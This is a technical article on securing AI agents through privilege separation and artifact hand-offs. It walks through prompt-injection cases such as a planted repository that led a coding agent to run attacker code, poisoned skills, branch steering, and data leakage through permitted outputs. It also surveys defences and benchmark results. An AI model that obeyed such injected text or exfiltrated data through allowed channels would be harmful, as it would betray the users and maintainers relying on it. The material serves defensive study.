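# Privilege-Separated AI Agents That Hand Over Artifacts: What the Separation Protects and Where It Fails

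## Privilege separation and the artifact hand-off

An AI agent is a language model with tools that let its output open files, run programs or send requests to other services. Privilege separation splits a system so that the part exposed to hostile input lacks the powers an attacker wants. A privilege-separated agent can read and draft, but it holds no credentials that could change anything outside its own workspace. Its last step is to write an artifact, which is a file or structured record such as a patch or a report. Other components, together called the trusted pipeline, hold the credentials, check the artifact and carry out the permitted actions. The agent is the artifact's producer, and anything that later acts on the artifact is a consumer. Engineers have divided conventional programs this way for more than twenty years. The difficulty with agents is that the artifact crosses the boundary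 by design, and an attacker who controls the producer can decide what the artifact contains.

### A bug report from a stranger

Suppose a stranger posts a bug report on a software project's public issue tracker, and the maintainers want an agent to read it and produce a fix.

Under direct access, the agent holds a write token (a secret string that lets its holder change the repository) and a shell, through which it can run any command the machine accepts. It reads the report, finds the fault, edits the files, runs the tests and publishes the change. This is convenient, but anyone who gains control of the agent also gains the token and the shell, and can rewrite unrelated code or copy secrets off the machine. A component's blast radius is everything an attacker can affect once they fully control that component. Here it includes the whole repository and most of the machine.

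*Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine* (Hall and Engelbrecht, 2026) shows how much an attacker can reach through a coding agent on a developer's own computer. The researchers, who work with 0DIN, Mozilla's bug-bounty programme for AI systems, built a repository in which every file looked ordinary. They asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to get the project running. The agent followed the setup notes, met an error that the researchers had planted, and applied the fix that the error message recommended. The fix fetched and ran code that they controlled from outside the repository. This gave them an interactive session under the developer's account, with access to the cloud credentials and API keys stored there. The agent had treated setup text from an unknown source as part of its job, and it had all of the developer's authority while it did so. Hall and Engelbrecht address the first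 problem. They want agents to show everything a setup command will run, including any code it fetches, and they advise developers to treat unfamiliar setup instructions as untrusted code. They report no success rate, so their work shows that the attack is possible but not how often it works.

A hand-off addresses the second half. The agent runs in a disposable container with a copy of the code and the bug report, but no write token. It can edit its copy and run the tests there. When it finishes, it leaves a patch, which lists the lines to add and remove, and a structured request with a few fixed fields that specify the action (opening a pull request), the title and the issue. A separate job then starts, with the write token but no language model. Its validator, deterministic code that accepts, rewrites or rejects artifacts, checks that the request is of a permitted kind and that the patch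 stays within permitted directories. The job then opens a pull request for a maintainer to review.

An attacker who takes over this agent can choose the text of a patch and the values of some fields. This gives the attacker much less power than a shell with credentials would, though the patch can still contain a back door. Removing the write token protects integrity (preventing unauthorised changes) but not confidentiality (preventing unauthorised disclosure), which depends on what the agent can read and where it can send it. An agent with private files in its container and an open internet connection can leak them without writing to the repository.

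### Prompt injection, and why the design assumes it succeeds

The usual way to take over such an agent is prompt injection, in which text in the material a model reads makes the model follow the attacker's instructions. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) explains this with almost the same example of a bug-fixing agent. The developer writes a prompt *p* ("inspect this bug report and fix the issues"). The application appends the untrusted data *d*, here the stranger's report, and the model computes its response, *F*(*p* ‖ *d*), from the joined string. If *d* describes a real fault but also contains a passing request for an additional file that opens a back door, nothing in the string marks that request as less authoritative than the developer's.

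Jacob and colleagues define prompt injection as any input that makes the model deviate from *p*, and they exclude plain falsehoods. For example, if the report wrongly describes a security check as a bug and the agent removes the check, their definition doesn't cover it because the agent has stuck to its task. The resulting patch is just as harmful as one caused by prompt injection, so a hand-off has to cope with both injections and falsehoods.

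In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a form field and a careless application executes them. Parameterised queries prevent this by making the database engine treat the field as data whatever it contains. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models have no equivalent defence, because a model has no separate channels for data and instructions and only predicts the next token (a fragment of text) from the text so far. Filters, special training and markers around untrusted text all try to add this separation to a mechanism that lacks it. He concludes that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated. His argument is based on how current models work and is not a proof, but the measurements so far agree with it.

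Mithil Roshan and Shashank Nagesh tested stronger security prompts on a coding agent. According to IT-Online's *When AI goes rogue, the right words matter* (2026), the success rate of single-message attacks fell from 19.48% to 2.60%, while that of attacks over several exchanges fell only from 75% to 46.88%. Even a 2.60% success rate is poor protection for a public issue tracker, where an attacker can keep posting. If each attempt had an independent 2.60% chance of success, the probability of at least one success in a hundred attempts would be 1 − 0.974¹⁰⁰, or about 93%.

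In October 2026, the firm Forever Security obtained higher rates by planting instruction files in a user's Downloads folder. Its researchers said the attacks succeeded in more than 90% of attempts against OpenAI's Codex and about 50% against Claude Code (Help Net Security, *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder*, 2026). Forever sells protection against such files, and the two figures come from different attacks, so they are a poor basis for ranking the products, but they do show what a motivated attacker can achieve. Jacob and colleagues say that detectors and specially trained models often do well on fixed test sets but fail against adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence.

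A privilege-separated design therefore assumes that the attacker already controls the agent completely. David C similarly recommends that designers constrain the system's actions with deterministic safeguards and judge the impact of an injection by the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. He cites a rule from a discussion between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model processing a party's text keeps only that party's privileges. For example, if a stranger can post to the issue tracker but cannot write to the repository, an agent reading the stranger's report should not be able to write to the repository either. The threat model for GitHub's Agentic Workflows service, described in GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026), likewise assumes that the agent will actively try to abuse its legitimate channels.

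The assumption simplifies the analysis because engineers do not have to estimate how well a particular model resists a particular attack, and the result still holds when a new model or a cleverer attack appears. They only have to study permissions and interfaces, which they know how to do.

### Least privilege and the splitting of OpenSSH

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists eight design principles for protection mechanisms. One of them, least privilege, requires every program and every user to operate with the smallest set of privileges that the job needs. Taking the write token away from the agent follows this principle. Least privilege is mainly meant to limit the damage from an accident or error, but it also leaves fewer programs to audit when someone suspects misuse of a privilege. Another principle on the list, "separation of privilege",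 is easily confused with it but means that a lock should need two keys, as a bank's safe-deposit box does. A project follows separation of privilege if it merges a patch only after both the validator and a maintainer have approved it.

Least privilege alone does not protect a program that needs extensive privileges and also reads hostile input. OpenSSH, the widely used remote login software, had this problem. Its server process kept superuser rights (full control of the machine) throughout each connection because it had to sign with the machine's private key and create terminals for users. The same process interpreted network data from anyone who connected, so a single programming error in that code could give an attacker control of the machine.

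*Preventing Privilege Escalation* (Provos, Friedl and Honeyman, 2003) describes dividing the process in two. An unprivileged child handled all network traffic, including parsing and decompressing packets. Before login, it ran under an otherwise unused user identity and had an empty, read-only directory as its entire file system. A small privileged parent, the monitor, held the private key, checked passwords and created terminals.

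The child sent short requests to the monitor over a socket, a local two-way channel. Each request began with a 32-bit length and an 8-bit type number. The monitor kept a table of the types it would accept at each stage of the login, some of them only once, and shut down if it received anything else. When the connection needed a signature, the child sent a hash (a short digest) of the exchanged values, and the monitor returned the signature without sharing the key. For a password, the child passed on what the user had typed, and the monitor returned only whether it was correct. After a successful login, the child handed its state to the monitor and exited. The monitor then started a new child with only the logged-in user's rights.

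Provos and colleagues assumed that an attacker could take complete control of the child and make any system call from it. The attacker could then still open local network connections, exhaust the machine's resources, or send malformed requests in the hope of finding an error in the monitor. The risk from malformed requests made the interface the critical part of the attack surface, the set of points where an attacker's input can influence a privileged component. They therefore kept the number of request types small and urged careful auditing of the code behind them.

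They counted 17,589 lines of code, about two thirds of the total, that now ran without privilege and 8,391 that ran with it, including 900 in the monitor. They estimated that two thirds of future programming errors would give an attacker no extra privilege, but called this a back-of-the-envelope figure, since it assumes that errors are spread evenly through the code. Their review of five reported vulnerabilities is more persuasive. They found that the split would have contained all five, including some that were unknown when they wrote the code. One was in a third-party compression library, so no audit of OpenSSH's own code could have caught it. Login time with compression went from 0.775 to 0.777 seconds. OpenSSH's developers have since made privilege separation mandatory.

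The precedent carries over to agents, but a patch is much harder to check than the requests OpenSSH's monitor received. Those requests were narrow questions with definite answers, such as whether a password matched. A patch is free-form program text, and no table can list the acceptable ones. The trusted job in the running example can mechanically check that a patch touches only the permitted files, but not that the patch is good.

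### The confused deputy

An attacker can exploit a privileged program's permissions even when the program runs exactly as written. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* named this problem and illustrated it with a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler had permission to write in its own directory, which held its usage statistics and the company's billing file. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The user had no permission to overwrite it, but the compiler did, and the billing records were lost.

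Hardy argued that the problem arose because the compiler acted with authority from two sources, its own and the user's, and could not state which one it was using for a given file. Checking for the billing file's name would not have solved this, because the directory held other sensitive files and would acquire more. He favoured capabilities, references that identify a file and grant the right to use it. The user would then have had to supply a capability for the output file, and could not have supplied one for the billing records.

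The bug-fixing agent with direct access is a deputy of this kind because it carries the maintainers' authority and reads the stranger's text. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies because, in his view, their confusion can't be repaired as a conventional program's can. Attackers have noticed this weakness. The vendor Ox Security examined open-source components between July and October 2026, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* gives its results for agent skills, the packages of instructions that agents load. Of the skills that Ox flagged as suspicious, 26% contained prompt injection or tool poisoning (hostile text in a tool's description), and none contained code that ran on installation. Ox's research lead, Moshe Siman Tov Bustan, said, "The agent already has the permissions it needs."

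A hand-off takes authority away from the agent, but if it is designed carelessly, the stranger can still trick the trusted pipeline into misusing its own authority. For example, the structured request might have a field for the branch (the line of development) to patch, and the privileged job might write to whatever branch that field specifies. The stranger could then use the agent to enter the release branch, and the job would overwrite it, just as Tymshare's compiler overwrote the billing file. Following Hardy's remedy, the maintainers can set the target branch in their own configuration and issue the job a token that works only for that branch, so that nothing in the artifact can redirect the job.

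### Four kinds of consumer

How much harm a hostile artifact can do depends on what receives it. In the running example, the obvious consumer is a fixed program, the job that reads the request and applies the patch. It cannot follow instructions written in English, so an attacker has to find an error in its code or a field that grants more than its designers realised, as with the branch name above. Such a program can be short enough for people to audit line by line, like OpenSSH's 900-line monitor.

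Tools that execute the artifact are more dangerous. A patch is source code, and the project's test runner or build system will run it. Even if the validator handled the patch correctly as text, the attacker's code runs with whatever credentials the test job holds. The repository in the 0DIN demonstration worked the same way. Each file passed inspection when read, and the harm came from running them. A test job therefore needs a container with as few secrets as the agent's own.

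When another language model uses the artifact, perhaps to review a patch or plan the next step, the artifact can pass on a prompt injection. For example, a comment in the patch may contain instructions for the reviewer. Jacob and colleagues therefore restrict what the model that reads untrusted data can send to the model that chooses actions. It can send only numbers, true-or-false values and choices from a list the designer has vetted in advance, not free text. Willison's earlier dual-LLM pattern is stricter and hides the content from the privileged model entirely, so a model fixing a bug would have to guess where the bug is.

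The last kind of consumer is a person, here the maintainer who reads the pull request. A person can notice that a patch makes no sense, which a validator cannot, but people get tired and approve things out of habit. Forever Security found that a rigged project could read files across a developer's disk through the browsers built into several coding assistants. Anthropic and Microsoft declined its reports, saying that the developer must first confirm trust in the project folder. Forever's Gal Weizman replied in Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026) that an untrusted project is unusable in these tools, "so everyone just hits 'Trust'". He was disputing the vendors' rejection of his company's reports and offered no measurements, but his objection applies to any design whose last safeguard is a person clicking to approve.

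The same patch often goes to all four consumers in one afternoon. A job applies it to a fresh copy of the code, the test runner executes it, a model comments on it, and a maintainer merges it. A validator that fully protects the job may do nothing for the other three.

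## What can be proved about an agent that can only hand over artifacts

A short argument about sets shows how far a hand-off protects the outside world from a compromised agent. Let *A* be the set of all artifacts that the agreed format can express. The validator *v* accepts or rejects each one, and *e*(*a*) is the effect that the consumer brings about when it acts on an accepted artifact *a*. An attacker who fully controls the producer can write any artifact in *A*, but only accepted artifacts reach the consumer. The attacker can therefore cause only the effects in the set

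*E* = { *e*(*a*) : *a* ∈ *A* and *v*(*a*) = accept }.

If the agent has direct access, the corresponding set contains everything its credentials allow, in any order and any number of times. The argument uses no facts about the language model. If the validator also rewrites artifacts, *e* applies to the rewritten version and the formula stays the same.

In the running example, suppose the format allows one comment on the issue and one pull request per run. The validator rejects comments over 1,000 characters and patches outside two permitted directories. A run can then produce a comment, a pull request, both, or neither. With the write token, the attacker could also have deleted branches, overwritten the release branch or opened a thousand pull requests. No artifact in *A* expresses any of those actions, so they are not in *E*.

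*E* is still enormous. It contains every possible comment of up to 1,000 characters and every possible patch to the permitted directories, including those with back doors. The argument limits the kind, place and number of effects, but not their quality. The limit on number applies only to a single run, so a stranger who posts fifty bug reports can cause fifty comments and fifty pull requests unless the trusted pipeline keeps a count across runs.

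### The premises

The result depends on three premises. One is that the agent can affect things outside its workspace only through the artifact. If the container also has an open network connection, or shares a build cache with a privileged job, the attacker can do anything that route allows without going through the validator.

The validator also has to be correct, which is difficult when two programs interpret the same file. A validator might compare the paths in a patch with a list of permitted directories as plain text, while the tool that applies the patch follows links in the file system. A path that passes the check could then lead outside those directories. The validator can prevent this by resolving each path exactly as the applying tool will before comparing it with the list.

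Finally, the consumer has to do *e* and nothing more. The designers may have taken *e* to be "add this text to a new branch", but if a build system automatically runs whatever appears on a new branch, the real effect could be anything the build system's credentials allow. If the consumer is a language model with privileges, *e* is not even a fixed function, because nobody can list in advance what the model will do with a given text. The designers then have to assume it could do anything its own tools allow, so they can prove no more than they could if the agent had direct access.

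*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which models agent programs in a small formal language, contains a similar theorem. Even if the model is fully compromised, the plan it writes is a program that can act only through a trusted library of tools, whose functions check the labels on data before every sensitive action. The theorem assumes that the library's developer labels the data sources correctly and keeps the checks in place, and that the plan does not contain *endorse*, an operation that declares untrusted data trustworthy. Two attacks in the paper succeeded, both against plans that endorsed the attacker's data. The software around the model can restrict endorsements, and the model has to write them before it reads anything untrusted, so an attacker cannot simply ask for one.

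### How much a compromised agent can leak

Confidentiality has a matching argument. A compromised producer can leak only what it can read, and in one run it can send only as much as an artifact can carry. If the validator accepts *N* different artifacts, then

leakage per run ≤ min( *H*(*S*), log₂ *N* ) bits,

where *S* is everything secret that the producer can read and *H*(*S*) is its entropy, roughly the number of bits it takes to describe *S*.

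The capacity term can be large. ASCII has 95 printable characters, so each can carry log₂ 95, or about 6.57 bits, and a comment of 1,000 characters can carry about 6,570 bits. A random 20-character access key drawn from an alphabet of 64 contains 120 bits, so one comment has room for 54 such keys. Shrinking the artifact slows the leak but does not stop it. At one bit per run, an attacker needs 120 runs to get a whole key. The formula also omits signals outside the artifact, such as how long the run took.

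Removing the agent's write access does not affect *S*, and a permitted comment on a public issue tracker can still carry any secret in the container to the stranger. Purdue University's *Integrity*, a lecture on access control, explains that a program cannot leak confidential information without reading it, but can introduce bad data without reading anything. Designers can therefore protect confidentiality by keeping secrets out of the container. They cannot protect integrity the same way, because an agent that has read nothing secret can still write a back door.

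### Biba's rule

Kenneth Biba made distrust of low-grade sources a general rule in MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977). His model gives every program and piece of data an integrity level. In its strict form, a program may not write to anything above its level or read anything below it, so less trusted programs cannot corrupt what more trusted ones rely on. This reverses the older military rule for secrecy, under which a program may not read above its clearance or write below it.

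Biba also described a low-water-mark version, which suits agents better. A program may read less trusted data, but its level drops to match the data's. An agent that starts with the maintainers' trust and reads a stranger's bug report falls to the stranger's level and can no longer write to the repository.

Applied strictly, Biba's rule would also forbid the hand-off, since the privileged job reads an artifact that an untrusted producer wrote. The hand-off relies on an exception that lets the validator raise the artifact's level after checking it. This exception is the endorsement that caused trouble in the LLMbda theorem, and it is only as reliable as the validator's check. For a fixed program that applies patches, checking the format and file paths may be enough. When the consumer is a privileged language model, any free text that passes the check could contain an injection. Several designs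 try to avoid this by controlling what the privileged model reads.

### Fixing the actions in advance

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) starts from the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, it must be impossible for that input to trigger a consequential action. The paper describes six patterns that follow this principle to different degrees. An agent built on any of them can no longer do arbitrary tasks.

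The action selector is the most restrictive pattern. The model translates a request into one of a few predefined actions and never receives the results, so text in the results cannot influence it. In the plan-then-execute pattern, the model does receive results, but it commits to a list of tool calls beforehand. For example, if a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss, the plan is to read the calendar and then email the boss. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge that an injection in a calendar entry can arbitrarily change the body of the email, even though it cannot add a third call, so the boss may receive a false schedule. The code-then-execute pattern, in which the model writes a program instead of a list, has the same weakness.

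The map-reduce pattern limits what each document can influence. To collect this month's invoices, for example, the system gives each file to a separate isolated model, which returns only whether the file is an invoice. An attacker can still get a hostile file wrongly included, but could have done the same by sending a real invoice. The context-minimisation pattern addresses hostile users by removing the user's prompt from the context before the model writes its reply.

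The remaining pattern is the dual LLM, which Willison (2023) proposed two years earlier in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. A privileged model takes the user's request and chooses actions. A quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. A controller, which is an ordinary program, passes data between them. It stores untrusted content in variables that are opaque to the privileged model, which sees only their names. To summarise an email, the privileged model requests it from the controller, which fetches the text and stores it as `$VAR1`. The privileged model then requests a summary of `$VAR1`, and the controller passes the text to the quarantined model and stores the answer as `$VAR2`. When the privileged model calls for `$VAR2` to be displayed, the controller puts the summary on the user's screen.

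*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) formally defines such defences and concludes that an injection cannot add a call in this pattern. This guarantee covers control flow, which is the choice and order of actions, but an injection can still corrupt the data flow. The paper on CaMeL, a later system from Google DeepMind, demonstrates this with a user who asks an assistant to send Bob a document that Bob requested at a meeting. Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The privileged model plans the right steps, but hostile text in the notes makes the quarantined model return the attacker's address, and the assistant sends the document to the attacker.

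Willison had already called his own solution "pretty bad". The quarantined model's output can still mislead the person who reads it, perhaps into copying private data onto a hostile website. He also worried about complexity, because one programming mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model removes all the protection.

### Tracking where data came from

CaMeL keeps the two models and adds a record of each value's origin. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. The privileged model writes its plan in a restricted form of Python before seeing any untrusted data, and a custom interpreter runs the plan. When the plan needs information from untrusted text, the interpreter calls the quarantined model and stores the answer in a variable. Each variable carries tags, called capabilities, that record which sources its value came from and who may read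 it. Before every tool call, a policy function checks the tool, the arguments and their tags, then allows or refuses the call. An injection can change the value of a variable, but it cannot issue instructions to the privileged model.

Bob's address is untrusted because the quarantined model extracts it from untrusted notes. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, gives a policy for a similar task under which the system sends an email only if the recipient's address is trusted. The system can ask the user about any other address. This closes the gap in the dual-LLM pattern, but someone has to write and maintain the policies. CaMeL's designers, whom Willison quotes, say that prompt injection is not fully solved and warn that users will stop reading approval requests if they get them constantly. An attacker can also still write the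 body of an email if the policy allows untrusted text there.

CaMeL's policies are also poorly suited to rules about a whole run, such as "one pull request per run", because each policy checks a single call as it happens. Nikolaou and colleagues translate the plan into a finite-state model and check it before any tool runs, against rules such as "never isolate a machine from the network without approval". Their model simplifies loops, so it may reject some safe plans. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that Python's dynamic types, exceptions and ability to inspect its own code make such advance analysis difficult and weaken any guarantee about information flow. The restricted subset removes some of this difficulty by excluding arbitrary `while` loops and uncontrolled `break` statements.

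In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) attach two labels to all data. An integrity label marks the data as trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label lists who may read it. When data is combined, the result keeps every restriction on its sources. If Alice, Bob and Carol may read one document and Bob, Carol and Dave may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a text that draws on both. Anything that mixes trusted and untrusted data becomes untrusted. Nobody can tell precisely which part of its context a model used, so the model's output takes the combined label of everything in that context, which amounts to applying Biba's low-water mark to a language model.

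An agent labelled this way would soon be barred from doing anything useful, since one untrusted email would lower the label of its whole conversation. The FIDES planner therefore hides a tool's result in a variable whenever reading it would lower that label, and leaves other results visible. Before each tool call, a policy engine can apply two rules. The integrity rule allows a consequential call only if trusted data alone determined the choice of tool and its arguments. The other rule allows a call that sends information out only if every recipient has permission to read that information. Designers can relax the integrity rule for particular arguments, for example by requiring a trusted recipient but allowing a message that quotes a web page.

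The guarantee then depends on which arguments the policy covers. Costa et al. describe an agent that summarises emails and sends the summary to a colleague. One email instructs the quarantined model to produce an empty summary. The agent still calls the right tool with the right recipient, but the colleague receives an empty summary. A stricter policy could require trusted arguments, but that would also block every legitimate summary of an untrusted email.

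Costa and colleagues' formal guarantee for confidentiality is called explicit secrecy. Secret data cannot flow directly into places that an attacker can see, but the agent's decisions can still reveal something about it. For example, a trusted plan might read private notes, then post "meeting confirmed" if they mention a merger and "meeting cancelled" if they don't. Both messages are constants from the plan and carry no secret label, yet a reader who knows the plan learns one bit about the notes. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* also finds that tags which follow data but not control flow are not enough for every plan. CaMeL's strict mode is intended to close this channel by also tagging whatever depends on a branch. Costa and colleagues decided against the stronger property of non-interference, under which secrets have no observable influence at all, because it would in effect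 ban any public action after the agent had read something private. Their model also excludes timing.

### When the data has to choose the action

Many tasks can't be done with a fixed plan. Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if a single sequence of tool calls and a single response would solve it whatever the data contained. Forwarding three emails is data-independent, but scheduling a meeting only if one of the emails asks for it is not, and neither is fixing a bug that a stranger has described. In the last two tasks, something derived from untrusted text has to influence what the privileged model does next.

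One option is to write a plan with branches, where the data determines which branch runs. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applies CaMeL to agents that operate a graphical screen and identifies an attack on such plans called branch steering. A fake button on a web page causes the model that interprets the screen to report something false, and the plan then follows a branch meant for another situation, which does harm in this one. No injected instruction reaches the planner and the control flow stays within the plan, so the formal guarantee holds even though the attack succeeds.

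*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) limits in advance the parameters and destinations that each branch may use. For example, a "buy" branch might be restricted to one shop and a maximum price, so that steering the agent into it achieves little. In terms of the set argument, this shrinks *E* until the designers can accept every effect in it, so it matters less which one the attacker picks.

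### Numbers and fixed choices in place of text

In type-directed privilege separation, the design by Jacob and colleagues from the previous section, the quarantined agent can pass the privileged agent only integers, floating-point numbers, true-or-false values and choices from a vetted list. It can combine these values in a record or in an array below a small maximum length.

For bug fixing, the quarantined agent reads the report and explores a copy of the repository. It then hands over a record containing one of 52 bug categories, one of three sizes of fix, and a list of suspicious regions of code. Each region consists of a file number, a start line, an end line and one of eight roles, such as "suspected to contain the bug". An ordinary program converts the file number back into a path. A planner that has never seen the report uses the record to write three repair plans in plain English.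 A judge that has seen the report compares the plans and returns only the number of the best one. The privileged agent uses the record and the chosen plan to write the patch on a clean copy of the repository.

An integer of unlimited size can encode an injected command, because every text of 100 printable characters corresponds to a whole number of at most 198 digits. An array of small integers can do the same, with one number per character. Jacob and colleagues argue that integers cannot contain a command, because a command needs some free text, but they also cap array length to prevent "decoding attacks", and so concede that integers can carry one. For such an attack to work, the privileged model would have to decode the numbers and then obey the result, which seems unlikely when it expects a line number. But that is a judgement about how models behave, and the design was supposed to make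 such judgements unnecessary. Costa and colleagues, who suggest passing true-or-false values and fixed choices in a similar way, claim only that a true-or-false value is "unlikely" to lead to an injection.

The claim becomes much stronger when the ranges are tight. In the shopping agent that Jacob and colleagues built, the quarantined agent reduces each product review to two scores from 0 to 10. A designer could inspect all 121 possible pairs. Capacity, the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible messages, is one way to compare formats. The calculations below assume a repository with 500 files of 2,000 lines each.

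| What crosses to the privileged agent | Capacity |
|---|---|
| One true-or-false value | 1 bit |
| Two review scores from 0 to 10 | about 7 bits |
| One of 10 bug types, one file and one line | about 23 bits |
| The 52-category record with one code region | about 40 bits |
| The same record with 20 code regions | about 665 bits |
| 100 free printable characters | up to about 657 bits |

The 23 bits come from 10 × 500 × 2,000, or ten million possible messages, each of the form "this type of bug, in this file, at this line". A hundred free characters allow 95¹⁰⁰ messages, including any short instruction in English. The record with 20 regions has slightly more capacity than the free text, so the format's safety depends heavily on limiting the length of the list, which the quarantined agent could otherwise fill as it likes. Capacity is only part of the comparison, because a model readily follows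 an English sentence but would first have to decode a list of line numbers.

A small number can also point to a large text. Once the privileged agent has a file and a line, it opens the file and reads it. If an attacker had already put hostile comments in the repository, perhaps inside a copied library, about 20 bits could direct the agent to them. The guarantee therefore holds only if the maintainers already trust the repository's contents.

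In *Twin Agent*, Hu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) drop the restriction on types and limit the length of each message instead. Their quarantined agent may send free-text hints of up to 100 characters in the coding tests. They assume that an attacker will struggle to find an injection that short that both evades a detector and works on the privileged model. They offer no formal guarantee, and their own adaptive attack succeeded in 4.7% of runs. The cap also applies only to each hint, and the agent may send one at every step, so twenty steps allow more than 13,000 bits.

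These limits on capacity do not address false information, which Jacob and colleagues exclude from their threat model and list as a limitation of their method. In the earlier example, a report presents a security check, such as the one at login, as a bug. If the quarantined agent believes the report, it hands over the category "incorrect conditional logic or predicate", the number of the login file, and the lines that contain the check. Every field has a permitted type and value. The privileged agent, which has read none of the stranger's text, goes to those lines and removes the check. In their terms the resulting patch is "guaranteed to be safe", since no injected instruction shaped it, but anyone can now log in. Ten million possible messages are more than enough for an attacker to specify the line they want removed. The validator in the running example would accept the patch, so the project's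 tests or the maintainer would have to catch the missing check.

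## Experiments on agents split by privilege

A formal guarantee doesn't show how much useful work a separated agent can still do, or how often attacks succeed where the guarantee has a gap. Researchers measure both with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring procedure. An agent's utility is the share of legitimate tasks it completes, and its attack success rate is the share of attacked runs in which the attacker reaches their goal.

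These experiments repeatedly use two benchmarks. SWE-bench Lite has 300 problems from the issue trackers of real software projects, each with tests that a correct patch must pass. AgentDojo has 97 tasks for an assistant that handles simulated email, banking, chat and travel bookings, with attacks planted in the data that the assistant's tools return.

### Typed records in three tasks

Jacob and colleagues built two versions of each of three agents. One had no defence, and the other used their typed hand-off, which keeps free text away from the agent that acts.

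The shopping agent worked on WebShop, an imitation online shop with about 1.2 million products, and received 500 requests. The attacker posted a review of the product the agent was looking for, with instructions for the agent to leave the page and buy something else. In the separated version, the privileged agent received the number of reviews and their median support and relevance scores instead of the reviews themselves. The median itself gives some protection, because one hostile review among many barely changes it.

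The calendar agent arranged meetings by email between 100 pairs of simulated people. The attacker was the person at the other end, who answered every message by demanding the user's calendar for the week. The privileged agent received only a list of proposed times, chosen from fixed one-hour slots. The meeting's description was held in a variable that this agent could not read, and went straight into the calendar. This design keeps an injection out of the negotiation, but it leaves the attacker's text in a calendar that the agent will treat as trusted the next time it runs. Each trial ended with the booking, so the experiment did not test a second run.

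For bug fixing, the researchers used 180 problems from SWE-bench Lite. The attacker added a request to each bug report for an unrelated file at the top level of the repository.

| Task and model | What crossed to the privileged agent | Utility, undefended → separated | Attack success, undefended → separated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping, GPT-4o | Two scores per review | 21.8% → 22.4% | 31.7% → 0% |
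| Calendar, GPT-4o | A list of time slots | 90.0% → 91.0% | 63.0% → 0% |
| Bug fixing, GPT-5.2 | Bug category, size of fix, code regions and the chosen repair plan | 68.3% → 45.0% | 98.9% → 0% |

The shopping and calendar agents showed no measurable loss, with differences of only three requests in 500 and one email thread in 100. The bug-fixing agent's correct patches fell by a third, from about 123 to 81. Jacob and colleagues attribute the drop to losing the natural-language detail in real bug reports, which a record of categories and line numbers leaves out. They also needed considerable testing on a separate set of problems before settling on the record's fields.

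The zeros for attack success mainly confirm that the code worked as designed, because each task used one fixed attack text and the typed format would have blocked almost any other text too. The runs did not include the attack that the format lets through, a false but plausible bug report.

The undefended bug-fixing agent was already handing over an artifact, since it worked in an isolated container on a copy of the repository and its only output was a patch. The attacker's file still ended up in 98.9% of those patches. Taking away an agent's credentials does not make hostile patches rarer. A validator that allows changes only in certain directories would have rejected these patches because the file was at the top level, but an attacker who knew the rule could have asked for the file to be put in a permitted directory.

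### Isolation and formatting in OpenClaw

Most hand-offs take the dangerous tool away from the agent that reads untrusted text and also force that agent's output into a fixed format. Cheng and Tsao (2026), of the security company Trend Micro, tested these two measures separately in *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw*. OpenClaw is an open-source platform for agents with many tools.

Cheng and Tsao took their attacks from LLMail-Inject, a Microsoft challenge in which participants wrote emails meant to trick an email assistant into sending a message to the attacker. From the 461,640 submissions, they took 22,899 distinct texts that had worked in the challenge and tried them on a single agent running GPT-5 mini. They then tried the 649 (2.83%) that still worked on three other arrangements.

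In the full design, a reader agent opens the emails but can only store a summary. An actor agent holds the tool that sends email and sees only that summary, a JSON record (text with named fields) containing the sender, the subject, a summary of the body and a list of action items. This design stopped all 649 attacks. When the two agents were isolated but didn't use the JSON format, two attacks succeeded (0.31%). When a single agent used the JSON format and kept the email tool, 92 succeeded (14.18%). Attacks that tried to extract budget figures were the most successful against the single agent, at 28.3%.

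Isolation clearly accounted for most of the reduction in successful attacks. The final drop, from two successes to none, is too small to credit to the format, because zero successes in 649 trials is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.5%. The 14.18% figure is also hard to interpret. Cheng and Tsao chose the 649 attacks because each had worked once, but language models vary from run to run. Some of the attacks would probably have failed on a second try against the unchanged agent, and the paper doesn't report such a test.

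Cheng and Tsao describe isolation as a hard constraint that holds regardless of how the model behaves. This is true of the reader, which has no email tool, but the actor has one and reads a free-text summary of the email body. Injected content appeared in 63.7% of summaries in the full design. A validator checked for email addresses, fragments of tool calls and common injection phrases, but the researchers had set it only to record what it found, so every summary went through. The actor therefore received hostile material in most runs and did not act on it. The zero attack success rate depends partly on how GPT-5 mini responds to an injection that another model has paraphrased. Cheng and Tsao acknowledge that they did not try attacks written to survive a summary. They also give no utility figure, and a pipeline that never sent email would have had the same attack success rate.

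### Twin Agent's short hints

Typed records omit details needed for tasks such as bug fixing, but free text lets through too much untrusted content. Twin Agent, from Hu and colleagues, is a compromise that runs two nearly identical agents side by side. The Explore Agent reads everything, including a stranger's bug report, but its commands never run. The Safe Agent can edit the repository and run commands, but it never sees the report. At each step, the Explore Agent reviews the Safe Agent's actions so far and may send it a hint of limited length. Because both agents share this history, the hint only has to supply what the Safe Agent is missing for its next action.

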